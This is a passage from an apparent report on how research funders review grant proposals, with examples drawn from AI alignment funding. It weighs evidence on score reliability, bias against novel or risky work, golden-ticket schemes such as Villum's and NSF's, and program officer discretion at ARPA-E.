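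The low-scoring proposals that do get funded are also unusual. Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008 and found that NIH had funded about one in six of those scored between 25 and 30, and one in thirty-two of those between 35 and 40. Staff picked the ones they thought stood out. They also negotiated changes, so an applicant might drop a flawed experiment after the review and keep the same score. Both practices make low-scored grants look better than typical proposals with those scores, so peer review looks worse than it is. Smaller budgets and later starts for the same grants bias the comparison in the opposite direction, and the net effect is unknown.

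Comparing funded applicants with rejected ones doesn't solve the problem, because funding itself affects what people produce. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* estimates that a standard NIH grant adds about one publication over five years, a small increase of 7%. The comparison is also difficult because rejected applicants often work on something else, so their later papers are better evidence about them than about their proposals.

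Li and Agha think it unlikely that NIH systematically rejects high-potential work, because grants with better scores tended to have better results among those they could observe. This conclusion goes further than their evidence supports, since a brilliant proposal that a whole committee misunderstood would get a very poor score, and their data include almost no proposals with such scores.

Lindner and Nakamura say a proper test would require a funder to pay for proposals chosen at random from the entire range, leave them unchanged after review, and judge the results by a valid measure. Few public funders would knowingly support proposals that their panels had ranked last. A partial lottery allows a limited version of this test because chance picks the winners within the lottery band. A later section describes a randomised comparison from New Zealand. Machine learning conferences allow another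 limited test, since many rejected papers appear elsewhere and collect citations. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) uses this evidence to compare selection rules.

### If citations are the wrong measure

Even a perfect experiment would show only whether scores predict the chosen outcome, such as citations. Lindner and Nakamura give several reasons to distrust citations. Authors tend to cite papers that help their own argument, and striking positive results attract more citations than equally relevant small or null ones. Researchers rarely repeat each other's studies, and some results with over a thousand citations have turned out to be invalid.

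In alignment, citations can also make a biased panel look accurate. Suppose again that 30% of researchers belong to the takeover school and the rest to the reliability school, and that each school mostly cites its own papers. A panel drawn from the field in those proportions will tend to favour reliability projects, which will also collect more citations because more researchers are there to cite them. The panel's scores will therefore predict citations quite well, even if the takeover projects were more useful. A funder that then chose future reviewers for how well they predicted citations would strengthen the bias.

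### What an alignment funder could record

For projects with a measurable target, the best measure of results is probably a test on benchmarks the grantees have not seen, like those Chen and colleagues used. Such a test is quick, and its results are hard to dispute. But it leaves out theoretical work, and a method that passes on today's models may fail on the more capable systems the research is meant for.

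Independent replication would catch false results, which citations do not. The funder would have to pay for it, since researchers have little reason to replicate work unprompted. A result can also replicate without being useful.

A funder could also ask whether AI developers or government testers have adopted a method. Evaluators of health research already collect similar information. *A systematic evaluation of payback of publicly funded health and health services* used questionnaires to ask grant holders in Hong Kong how others had used their research, as well as what they had published. Grant holders have a reason to overstate how much others have used their work. AI companies may keep their methods secret, and they will more readily adopt a technique that improves a product than one that only guards against a distant danger.

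Follow-on funding is easy to count and can be very large, but it is weak evidence that a review panel chose well. *Using the payback framework to evaluate the outcomes of pilot projects* reports that 16 small medical grants, worth $812,067 in total, led to 20 further grants worth $23.4 million. These were selected cases from a programme of 183 projects. A more serious problem is that a further grant reflects another panel's opinion of another proposal, so using it to validate the first panel is close to circular. Counting the researchers whom a project trained and who stayed in the field has a related fault, because a school of thought can grow even if its ideas are wrong.

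Park and colleagues measured how closely a project's papers matched the aims of the original call. An alignment funder could use this measure to notice when grantees drift towards ordinary product improvement. The measure would also penalise a team that found something more important than what it set out to study.

For open-ended projects, the funder could ask applicants to state in advance what would count as an answer, including a negative one, and check later whether they had reached it. A theorist who shows that a promising definition of "goal" cannot work would then get credit for ruling it out. However, applicants might choose questions they are sure to answer.

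The remaining option is to have experts read the finished work after, say, five years, without knowing its original score. They can consider qualities that can't be counted, but their judgements will be about as noisy as other reviewers'. The funder would also have to keep the judgements of different schools of thought separate, as with the original scores, so it would have no single measure of success.

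A small fund will be slow to learn whether its review scores predict outcomes, whichever outcomes it picks. With 60 grants, a correlation of 0.25 or more in either direction would turn up by chance about one time in twenty. A fund would need about 780 grants, or thirteen rounds the size of the Alignment Project's first, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.1, which is close to what Fang and colleagues found. Several funders could reach that number sooner by pooling their records, if they agreed on the scoring scale and the outcomes before making the awards.

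## Whether panels mark down unconventional proposals

A panel may consistently reject unconventional work even if its members agree with each other and their scores predict citations. Many researchers believe that panels do this. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a review of the medical evidence, concludes that peer review is "probably anti-innovation".

Panels that mark down unconventional proposals are usually called conservative, but that can mean that reviewers dislike novelty, dislike risk, or prefer their own school of thought. A reviewer might mark down the theoretical project on what it means for a system to have a goal because she has never seen anything like it, because it will probably produce nothing within two years, or because her school considers the question unimportant. Her score would look the same in each case, but the funder would need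 a different remedy. If novelty puts her off, a clearer explanation or a pilot result may help. If she dislikes risk, staff can remind her that the fund is paying for sixty projects and can accept some failures. If she favours her own school, the funder probably has to bring in other reviewers.

Novelty and risk are easy to confuse, but a proposal can have one without the other. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, give the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who proposed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. This contradicted decades of medical opinion, but the test was straightforward, and Marshall swallowed the bacteria himself. In the late 1970s, the teams racing to make insulin from recombinant DNA used an established technique for splicing genes, but they could still have failed at several later steps or lost to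 a competitor.

### Novelty before and after the results are in

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the best experiment on novelty, which took place inside a real competition at an American medical school. The competition collected 150 proposals on endocrine disease, each setting out a hypothesis in about six pages. The twelve best won $2,500 each and a better chance in a later contest for seed grants. The organisers recruited 142 researchers from the school and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Applicants and evaluators did not see each other's names.

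Boudreau and colleagues measured how close an evaluator was to a proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. The closest evaluators gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones did. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, the closeness itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws. Specialists were not especially harsh on proposals that were both close to their own work and novel, which counts against the idea that they were protecting that work.

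This is a problem for funders even if specialists are right about the flaws. If staff send a proposal on jailbreaks to jailbreak specialists and a theoretical proposal to generalists, the theoretical one may score up to a point higher merely because its reviewers know less about the subject.

Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by counting its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty came mainly from the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight-line fit, which puts the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel, is therefore misleading. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on closeness because researchers cannot assign novelty at random, and because the necessary background data existed for only 689 of the 2,130 reviews. At about 14 reviews per proposal, that is roughly 49 proposals,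 so the penalty may come from about ten very novel ones. Boudreau and colleagues controlled for the applicants' publications and citations, but they could not rule out that very novel ideas have worse prospects.

Journals seem to treat novelty differently. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, obtained review files from 49 journals: *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 journals in the physical sciences. They called a manuscript novel if its reference list combined journals that authors rarely cite together. Editors accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32%. Most of this preference came from editors, while reviewers were roughly neutral. At *Cell*, editors favoured the most novel fifth by 18 points even among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally well. Manuscripts did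 best if they combined a few unusual references with a mostly conventional list.

These figures may overstate how well novel papers do in peer review. Teplitskiy and colleagues mostly had to work from published reference lists, so they lost manuscripts they could not trace to a published version, including 46% of *Cell*'s rejections. If very novel papers are the hardest to publish elsewhere after a rejection, many of them would be among the missing manuscripts. Teplitskiy and colleagues consider a severe bias unlikely.

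Even if the journal result is right, it probably doesn't carry over to grants. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which reviewers have no bias and value findings that change their minds. Suppose reviewers give one hypothesis a 10% chance of being true and another an 80% chance. A journal reviewer who reads convincing proof of the unlikely one raises her belief by 90 points, compared with 20 for the likely one, so she prefers the surprising paper. A grant reviewer sees only a plan and has to allow for the chance that the hypothesis is false. She can expect 0.1 × 90 = 9 points from the unlikely hypothesis and 0.8 × 20 = 16 from the likely one, so she prefers the safer proposal, although her tastes are exactly the same. (The numbers are only an illustration. Counting what she would learn from disproofs doubles both figures and leaves the order unchanged.)

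Grant applicants also have fewer chances to answer reviewers' doubts. *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review* notes that grant review usually has a single round without revision, and that reviewers focus on whether the project is feasible.

Grant renewals fall somewhere in between, since the committee can see what the first grant produced. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured novelty in NIH renewals by new pairs of keywords, much as Boudreau and colleagues did, and found that NIH renewed novel grants more often than others. The three sets of data suggest that reviewers are wary of new ideas and much less wary of new results, though this is only a plausible reading because the data differ in other ways too. So an alignment funder could let applicants attach a result wherever a quick test exists, such as the half-hour training trials that Chen and colleagues ran, but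 theorists would have little to attach.

### Risky work at renewal

Although NIH rewarded novelty at renewal, it renewed risky grants less often. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied 103,164 funding periods of R01 and equivalent grants between 1980 and 2015, of which 45% led to a renewal. They had no direct measure of risk, so they estimated it in four ways from the papers each grant had produced:

- *Extreme outcomes* is the distance between the grant's most-cited and least-cited papers.
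- *Disruption* is high if later authors cite one of its papers without citing the earlier work behind it.
- *Pivoting* is the share of keyword pairs that were new to the investigator.
- *Standing out* is the share that no other funded researcher in the same institute and review committee was using that year.

The table shows the difference in renewal rates, in percentage points, adjusted for the investigator's age, record and earlier funding, and for the institution, committee and year.

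| Measure | Lowest-risk tenth, compared with the middle | Highest-risk tenth, compared with the middle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Disruption | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Standing out | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

On every measure, the safest grants gained more than the riskiest lost, so NIH committees may be rewarding steady work at least as much as they punish bold work. For disruption, which was ranked in tenths of all biomedical papers from that year, the most disruptive grants did better than those just below them.

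New investigators were penalized more for risk on most of the measures. Members of the National Academy of Sciences were penalized less, though there were too few of them for a precise estimate. Azoulay and Greenblatt first wrote that novel research magnified the penalty. They were right to soften this to "tends to be sharper" in their revised abstract, because the penalty grew with novelty for pivoting and standing out but not detectably for the other two measures. They worry about these larger penalties because a committee knows least about newcomers and new topics, and so has most to learn from funding risky proposals that involve them.

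The main limitation is that Azoulay and Greenblatt could see only grants that NIH had already funded once. They call their estimates a lower bound because first-round panels had probably already removed the riskiest proposals. But a renewal committee judges whether the last grant was money well spent, which is somewhat different from judging a new proposal. A grant that produced one famous paper and one that nobody cited counts as risky on the first measure, and a committee may mark it down for the uncited paper rather than for the risk taken. The data also can't distinguish a refused renewal from a decision not to apply, and an investigator who has changed topics may prefer to seek a new grant. Azoulay and Greenblatt claim only a robust association.

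They also ask whether the penalty is too large. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones led to papers that patents cited more often, which is at best weak evidence that committees had held them to a higher standard. A few big successes can raise the average for risky grants even if those that just missed renewal would have achieved little, and the result reverses for extreme outcomes after adjustment for the first grant's productivity.

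Some evidence on first applications comes from the European Research Council, which funds individual researchers across all disciplines. According to *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024), its panels were biased against applicants with a history of high-risk research, mainly in the first stage, when panel members had only a brief project description and a CV. A funder that uses short first-stage proposals to save reviewers' time may therefore reject unusual applicants before anyone reads their full argument. However, as *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) explains, the council study treated novelty as one dimension of risk taking, so it can't show whether the panels disliked novelty or risk taking.

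### How a doubt spreads through a panel

Reviewers can find a project exciting and still score it poorly because of one doubt. In *Peer reviewers' dilemmas*, an interview study, a reviewer recalls worrying that the applicant behind a "terrifically exciting project" would end up "swamped with data". The reviewer later wondered whether the judgement had been too harsh.

Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, tested how such doubts affect scores. They had 605 experienced reviewers read two short summaries of invented proposals. Both were written to be equally strong on importance and originality, but one had no weaknesses and the other had a risky approach, a risky investigator or both. The risky version got a worse score from 65% of reviewers when only the investigator was risky, 79% when only the approach was, and 88% when both were. Once a risk was present, originality counted for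 less in the overall score. Reviewers also gave lower marks to the research environment, although its description had not changed.

Risk also made reviewers disagree more. The scale may explain part of this, since the flawless summary scored close to the best possible mark, which left little room for scores to differ. But scores also varied more for summaries with a risky approach than for those with a risky investigator, even though the median scores were similar. Reviewers' own tolerance for risk, which Gallo and Schmaling estimated from a personality questionnaire, did not predict their overall scores, so choosing risk-tolerant reviewers may help less than one would hope.

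Fewer than one in ten of the invited reviewers completed the experiment, and none saw a full proposal or took part in a discussion. The risky approach was also partly a badly designed one, because the later stages could not go ahead if the first failed, and a lower score for that may be sensible. Gallo and Schmaling note that the summaries described the risk in detail and the benefit only in general terms, which may have led reviewers to give the risk more weight. Real proposals often have the same imbalance, and a funder could ask applicants to say concretely who would use a positive result and how.

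In a meeting, reviewers also hear each other's doubts. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in two grant competitions, with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. The experiments varied whether evaluators saw scores from others that were higher or lower than their own. Evaluators changed their scores more after seeing lower ones. They also looked harder for weaknesses, while those who saw higher scores did not look correspondingly harder for strengths.

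This asymmetry particularly hurts disputed proposals. Suppose a reviewer who sees a lower score moves halfway towards it, but one who sees a higher score moves only a quarter of the way (these fractions are invented). A proposal that two reviewers both score 6 keeps its average of 6. A proposal with scores of 9 and 3 also starts with an average of 6, but after the reviewers see each other's scores, the 9 becomes 6 and the 3 becomes 4.5. The average falls to 5.25, though no one has raised a new objection. A funder can see such a drop if it records scores before the meeting, which it must do to measure reliability.

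Novelty does not seem to divide reviewers in the same way. Boudreau and colleagues found no wider spread of scores for novel proposals, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found no extra disagreement over novel manuscripts. Golden tickets and the choices of program officers at the American energy research agency ARPA-E can rescue disputed proposals. Such procedures may help risky projects more than novel ones, because there is no dispute to notice if every reviewer gives a strange idea a 5.

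### Favouring one's own school

There is much less evidence on whether reviewers favour their own school of thought. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign of self-interest, but they measured how close reviewers were to proposals by subject, and rival schools often study the same subject. Two researchers who both work on deception in language models could have nearly identical keywords but think each other's methods worthless.

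Real panels also know who the applicants are. Boudreau and colleagues contrast their experiment with a study of NIH committees by Li, who found that proposals citing a committee member's work were more likely to win. The committees' decisions on these proposals also matched a citation-based measure of quality more closely than their decisions on other proposals did. Members apparently favoured research connected with their own but judged its quality more accurately. A funder that excluded every reviewer with a connection to the proposal would reduce the favouritism but lose some of the reviewers' knowledge of the field. The evidence of favouritism is mixed, since other studies that Boudreau and colleagues cite found none towards work that cites the evaluator.

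### Proposals that nobody writes

All these comparisons cover only submitted work. If researchers expect a panel to reject unconventional ideas, many will submit something else, and studies of scores cannot detect the ideas they withheld.

Suppose twenty researchers each have an unconventional idea. The five with the strongest records propose theirs, and the other fifteen propose something safe instead. Even if the panel holds unconventional proposals to a higher standard, these five may be funded at the ordinary rate because they are better than ordinary applicants. Anyone who compared the scores would then find no penalty, even though three quarters of the unconventional ideas never reached the panel.

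Applicants seem to avoid or play down unconventional ideas because they expect panels to mark them down. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* compares five European and Dutch research grants with three Dutch prizes. The grant holders had shaped their proposals to suit panels they assumed were conservative. Some included a risky element but kept it separate from the core of the project, so that the rest could succeed if it failed. With only eight cases, the study can show how self-censorship works but not how common it is. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a private programme from the covid-19 pandemic, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies did not constrain them. Their plans included more ambitious programmes and hypotheses that others thought unlikely to succeed. The question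 was hypothetical, however, and some of these scientists might have stayed with their old topics anyway.

Comparisons of researchers under different funding rules provide stronger evidence. Azoulay and Greenblatt describe earlier work which found that biomedical scientists with long-term support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, took more risks than those with ordinary NIH grants.

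Telling researchers that failure is acceptable may not be enough to change what they propose. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* argues that outsiders can't verify how risky a project was or how hard the researcher worked on it. A researcher without results may have been bold or lazy, so her colleagues reward results, which gives her good reason to choose projects that reliably produce them. Special schemes for high-risk work can help, but at NIH they made up only 1.4% of comparable awards in 2021, and most applicants still had to satisfy an ordinary panel.

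A funder could ask applicants, in a confidential form that reviewers never see, what they would have proposed if funding were guaranteed. If the answers differ greatly from the proposals, the panels' scores are weak evidence of how the funder treats unconventional ideas.

### What to expect in alignment

None of these studies covers alignment proposals, so we can only infer which of these mechanisms would be stronger in a field without agreed methods.

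Favouritism towards one's own school should be stronger, because no shared standard obliges a reviewer to give credit to an approach she dislikes.

Doubts about the approach should also count for more in alignment research, because the field has no agreed methods and a reviewer can question almost any approach. Reviewers in Gallo and Schmaling's study penalised risky approaches more often than risky investigators. If these doubts produce more split scores, the asymmetry that Lane and colleagues found will hurt proposals more in the panel meeting. The field is also young and has many new investigators, who were penalised most for taking risks at NIH.

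It is harder to predict whether alignment reviewers will mark down novel proposals. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts misjudge very novel ideas because they interpret those ideas through the established knowledge of their field. This bias may be weaker in alignment, which has less established knowledge, but many of its reviewers come from machine learning and may bring that field's firm habits with them.

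Applicants to a new fund may censor themselves less at first, because they cannot easily guess what the panel likes. Guessing becomes easier once the fund publishes its first awards. If the first panel happened to favour one school of thought, researchers from the others may not apply to the second round, and the fund could easily mistake their absence for a lack of ideas.

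## Letting one reviewer overrule the panel

Most funders average a proposal's scores, which hides how strongly any one reviewer felt. Suppose three reviewers score one proposal 5, 5 and 5 out of 10 and another 9, 3 and 3. Both average 5, so a funder that requires at least a 6 rejects both, even though one reviewer thought the second was excellent.

Other ways of combining the scores would separate the two. The table adds a proposal that two reviewers liked and one hated.

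| Scores | Mean | Highest score | Variance | Gap between the top two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, 3, 3 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 7, 7, 1 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 0 |

The variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, is the same whether a panel has a lone supporter or a lone critic. Only the gap between the top two scores identifies a lone supporter.

Suppose each score is the proposal's true quality plus random error, and the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for every reviewer. Then the average captures all the information in the scores about the proposal's quality, and one reviewer's 9 was luck. But if the reviewers belong to different schools of thought, the 9 may have come from the only reviewer who shares the proposal's assumptions.

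Only reviewers from the takeover school, who make up 30% of the pool, would score the earlier theoretical project above the funding line. With three randomly chosen reviewers, its average score would pass only if all three came from that school, which has a 2.7% chance of happening. The chance that at least one comes from that school is 66%, or 97% with ten reviewers. A rule that let any one reviewer fund a project would therefore greatly help minority schools' proposals, both good and bad.

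### How researchers would treat a split score

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, tested how much weight biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants would give to disagreement among reviewers. NIH averages the scores of a committee of about twenty and funds proposals in order of average score, with exceptions about 5% of the time. Each participant took the role of the official who chooses between projects and ranked four real projects for funding, and did this four times. For each project, they saw the title, the abstract, thirty invented scores, and the average and spread of those scores. Because the experimenters assigned the scores independently of the projects, they could estimate how participants valued each feature of the scores.

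Participants accepted an average score 0.1 points lower in exchange for one more point of variance. At that rate, they would treat the proposal with 9, 3 and 3 as if it averaged about 5.8. They also preferred scores with a few very high marks, so they would probably rank that proposal above the one with 7, 7 and 1. Researchers whose field was closest to a project tolerated more disagreement about it, which is somewhat surprising because specialists usually score proposals more harshly.

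When Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to four sets of project scores, about 5% of funding decisions changed, or 10% with the specialists' preferences. In a separate experiment, participants whose budget shrank tended to drop the most disputed projects, but those whose budget grew did not notably add such projects. A larger budget alone may therefore not lead a funder to support more disputed work.

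The experiment measured what researchers say they would fund, so it can't show whether disputed projects turn out better. The formula is also hard to use in practice, because participants saw thirty scores per project and most funders have three to five. If scores follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from thirty scores has a standard error of about 26% of the true variance. With three scores the standard error is 100%, so a funder that rewarded variance would often favor projects whose scores varied widely by chance.

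### The Villum Experiment

A golden ticket keeps the average scores but lets a reviewer override them. Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has used one since 2017 in its Villum Experiment programme. As Wang describes it, each reviewer can guarantee funding for one proposal per round, whatever the other reviewers think. Reviewers at other funders would also have many candidates for a golden ticket. In four sections of a Swiss National Science Foundation call, 53 of the 239 unfunded proposals (22%) had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding boundary.

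Bloch, Utoft, Stage and Wooding (2026) used interviews and surveys to study how grantees of the Villum Experiment perceive risk. This method can show whether researchers feel freer to submit unusual ideas when they need to convince only one person, which matters because many applicants censor themselves. However, grantees may view the procedure favorably because it chose them. The method also can't show whether reviewers use their votes well, which would require following the proposals that won by a decisive vote and comparing them with others that the foundation could have funded for the same money.

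A funder that copies the idea has to decide how many tickets to issue. If forty reviewers each held one in a round with sixty awards, together they could decide two thirds of the awards. The funder could instead let a ticket only advance a proposal to the next stage. A bad choice then does less harm, but the final decision is made by people who may share the panel's doubts.

Tickets also make favouritism easier. A reviewer who wants to help a friend or ally normally has to outweigh two or more colleagues, but with a ticket she needs nobody's agreement. Barring reviewers connected to the applicant works poorly in a small school of thought, because it might leave nobody who understands the proposal.

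### What NSF has planned, and what it has started

NSF, the main American funder of basic research outside medicine, may soon provide better evidence. Its technology directorate described a golden ticket in 2023. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (3 April 2026) includes a "Metascience Unit" (metascience is the study of how science works, including how funders choose projects). According to Wang, the request proposes golden-ticket trials across the foundation.

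The White House took up the idea in July, when *Science* (Kratsios, 2026), a report to the president by his science adviser, recommended golden tickets and metascience units that could run controlled experiments on review. On 10 September NSF's acting head, Stone (2026), wrote in the letter *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* that the agency "will experiment" with golden tickets. Stone argued that they should bring up promising ideas that are too divisive for a committee, and should attract better reviewers by letting them use their own judgement. Stone added that every funded proposal must still meet a standard of rigour, so a ticket apparently would not excuse a proposal from every check.

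On 8 October, NSF announced that the Office of Metascience it was setting up would test new review methods and share its experiments openly, but the agency had not yet advertised for someone to run it. Some researchers doubt the agency's motives. In *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan* (Zhang, 2026), Mary Feeney, who once directed NSF's programme on the science of science, says such an office has to be "independent and trusted" and free of a hidden political agenda. Her worry applies strongly to golden tickets, because whoever picks the ticket holders influences which proposals can be funded against the panel's judgement.

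A small trial has probably begun, but little information about it is public. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) and COSSA's *White House Issues 'Golden Age of Science' Report and 2028 Research Priorities* both report that the White House document describes golden tickets as already under trial in NSF's technology directorate. rebuilding.tech's *Experimenting with NIH Funding* says that NSF launched the experiment with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and is running it privately, so the results may never become public. The directorate's list of pilots, *TIP Pilot Efforts*, does not mention the trial, and Stone's letter refers to future experiments.

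It is also unclear what NSF would measure. NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Evidence Plan* includes an assessment of recent changes to review, but it concerns the burden on applicants, the time to a decision and the hours spent on each proposal. None of these would show whether golden tickets lead NSF to fund good research. The Office of Metascience may take on that question, since NSF has promised it will assess new initiatives, "scaling what works and retiring what does not".

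### A test on rejected conference papers

Wang tried to answer the question without waiting for a trial, using papers that the machine learning conference ICLR had rejected. ICLR publishes every reviewer's score, even for rejected papers. The main sample contains 10,625 rejections from 2017 to 2024, excluding 2020, when the conference used an unusual scoring scale.

Wang tested four rules for choosing which rejected papers to add if the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year. Wang ranked the rejected papers by each rule, took the top of each ranking, and looked up how often those papers had been cited within about two years. Wang measured citations as a percentile among the same year's submissions, so a paper at the 60th percentile had more citations than 60% of them. Wang then compared each rule with a lottery among all the rejected papers.

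Three of the rules were the panel mean, the highest score and the variance. The fourth, lone support, was meant to imitate a golden ticket. It used the gap between the two highest scores, after statistically removing the part that could be predicted from the panel mean and the number of reviewers.

| Rule | Citation percentile, compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | +6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
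| Highest score | +5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Score variance | +1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Lone support | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

The panel mean beat lone support by 7.75 points (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). Lone support did about as well as drawing papers at random. The two met Wang's criterion for equivalence, a difference smaller than five points, when the extra places came to 10% of acceptances but not at 5%, where the estimate was less precise. Wang set the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results. The lottery was also easy to match because it included the weakest rejected papers, whereas funders who use lotteries normally draw only from proposals that reviewers considered good enough.

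Choosing by variance did 3.02 points better than choosing by lone support. Since variance also rises when one reviewer is unusually hostile, a paper with scores like 7, 7 and 1 may be a better choice than one with 9, 3 and 3. Wang treats this result as exploratory, and the rule's advantage over the lottery changed a lot from year to year.

Another comparison closely resembles the invented proposals at the start of this section. Wang paired rejected papers from the same year that had the same number of reviewers and the same mean score. In each pair, only one paper had a score at or above the level usually needed for acceptance. Among the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the difference was almost zero, at 0.17 points (−2.60 to 2.76).

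### Does the result carry over to golden tickets?

The 7.75-point figure is weaker evidence against golden tickets than it looks. Wang removed the panel's general opinion from the measure of lone support, then compared that measure with a rule based only on that opinion. This is a reasonable test of whether lone support adds information, and Wang detected no added information. But it poorly represents how a reviewer would use a ticket. A paper scored 6, 1 and 1 has a large gap between its top two scores, yet hardly any reviewer would use a ticket on a paper she gave a 6. She would more likely choose one she had scored 9 or 10, and ranking by the highest score did nearly as well as ranking by the mean.

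The paired comparison avoids this problem, but about 62% of the rejected papers had at least one score at or above the acceptance level. The comparison therefore mostly concerns mild support, whereas a ticket is for rare and strong support.

A scarce ticket may also provide information that a score doesn't. A reviewer can give five proposals a 9, but she can use her ticket on only one, so she has to decide which she would most regret losing. Conference scores don't reflect any such choice. ICLR also gives reviewers a new alias for every paper, so Wang could not tell whether a 9 came from somebody who gives everyone a 9. This probably matters less than the missing choice, because correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers barely reduced disagreement in the Norwegian data.

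Golden tickets are supposed to find rare breakthroughs, which average citation percentiles detect poorly. If support from a single reviewer raised a paper's chance of ending up in the top 1% from 1% to 2%, and changed nothing else, the average percentile would rise by only about half a point, well within Wang's margin of error. Wang acknowledges that the analysis doesn't cover the extremes. It also leaves out the 30% of rejected papers whose citations could not be traced. The results look similar under three different assumptions about these papers, but they may include the strange, unpublished ideas that golden tickets are meant to save.

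Papers also differ from proposals because a paper's reviewers have seen the results. A proposal's supporter might know from experience that the other reviewers lack that a method works, which would make her opinion more valuable than a paper reviewer's. She might equally have been persuaded by an appealing idea that hasn't been tested. We can't tell from the ICLR scores which is more common.

For alignment research, the study's most serious weakness is probably that it relies on citations, which favour the larger school. Lone support could therefore look worthless even if the lone supporters were right. The study doesn't show that they were right, though, and it is still the only direct comparison of these rules on rejected work. A fund that wants to use tickets should at least have to explain why the next proposals on its ranked list would be a worse use of the money.

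The fund could test this by giving, say, ten awards per round to proposals chosen by ticket and ten to the highest-ranked proposals below the funding line. Wang's gap of 7.75 points is about 0.3 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the fund would need about 180 awards of each kind, or eighteen rounds. It would learn something sooner by asking each ticket holder to write down, before the award, what she thinks the other reviewers have missed. After two or three years, researchers from more than one school could check whether she was right.

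## Giving the decision to program officers

A golden ticket lets a reviewer decide one award, while a program officer may decide dozens and sometimes also chooses the subject of the competition. Almost every funder gives its officers some discretion, and they can use much of it without openly disagreeing with a panel.

### Degrees of discretion

The mildest way to give program officers influence over the decision is to let them advise applicants. If an applicant calls before applying, a program officer may tell her that her idea suits the competition, or that she would do better to try elsewhere. If she then doesn't apply, no reviewer sees the idea and the funder has no record of a rejection.

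Officers often choose the reviewers too, so they can influence the result without overruling anyone. Two randomly chosen reviewers would fund the earlier theoretical project, which only the takeover school rates highly, 9% of the time. An officer who likes the project can make a good score nearly certain by picking both reviewers from that school, while an officer who dislikes it needs only one reviewer from the other school to block it.

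An officer's discretion is more visible when the officer departs from the ranking. Officials at each NIH institute compare the ranked applications with the institute's needs, and may recommend that its director fund a lower-ranked application first. They can do this because federal regulations make NIH's peer review recommendations "advisory only and not binding", as the Good Science Project, an American advocacy group, points out.

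Some funders let officers make small awards without outside review. NSF ran Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER) from 1990 to 2006. Wagner and Alexander (2013) explain in *Evaluating Transformative Research Programmes* that NSF wanted its officers to invest in high-risk work that might not pass ordinary peer review. The later version, EAGER, offers up to $300,000 over two years, and only NSF staff have to review the proposal. The ceiling limits the damage from a bad choice. Such a grant would suit a theorist who needs a year to find out whether a definition works, since she could then apply to an ordinary panel with a result instead of a plan. But the result won't help her get further funding if the panel thinks her question is unimportant.

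In the strongest form of this approach, one person runs a whole programme. DARPA, the American military's research agency, hires scientists and engineers for a few years and lets them choose which projects to fund. They may ask for outside opinions but need not follow them. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that other agencies empower officers in a similar way, to speed up grants and encourage riskier research. Supporters often cite the DARPA research that led to the internet and satellite navigation, but a few famous successes are weak evidence unless we also know how often DARPA's choices failed and whether a panel would have rejected the successful ones.

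### What ARPA-E's program directors chose

DARPA does not have to collect outside reviews, so its choices are hard to compare with a panel's. The comparison is possible at ARPA-E, the American energy technology agency modelled on DARPA, because ARPA-E collects reviews of every full proposal and then lets a program director depart from them.

At ARPA-E, the program director first designs a program around a technical target, such as a much cheaper battery for electric cars. Applicants send short concept papers, and the agency encourages some of them to write full proposals. Outside experts score the proposals from 1 to 5 on likely impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan, and applicants may reply to the criticisms. The program director then recommends projects to the head of the agency, who nearly always agrees. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment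 of ARPA-E* (2017), the agency's governing law gives program directors this discretion as an alternative to strict reviewer scoring.

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 full proposals to ARPA-E from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%. They also followed 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015. They called a project "promoted" if it would have missed the cutoff had ARPA-E chosen the same number of proposals by average score alone. The battery programme, for instance, chose 9 of 74 proposals, so any winner ranked below ninth counts as promoted. Of the finished projects, 55% were promoted, compared with about 69% if directors had ignored the scores completely.

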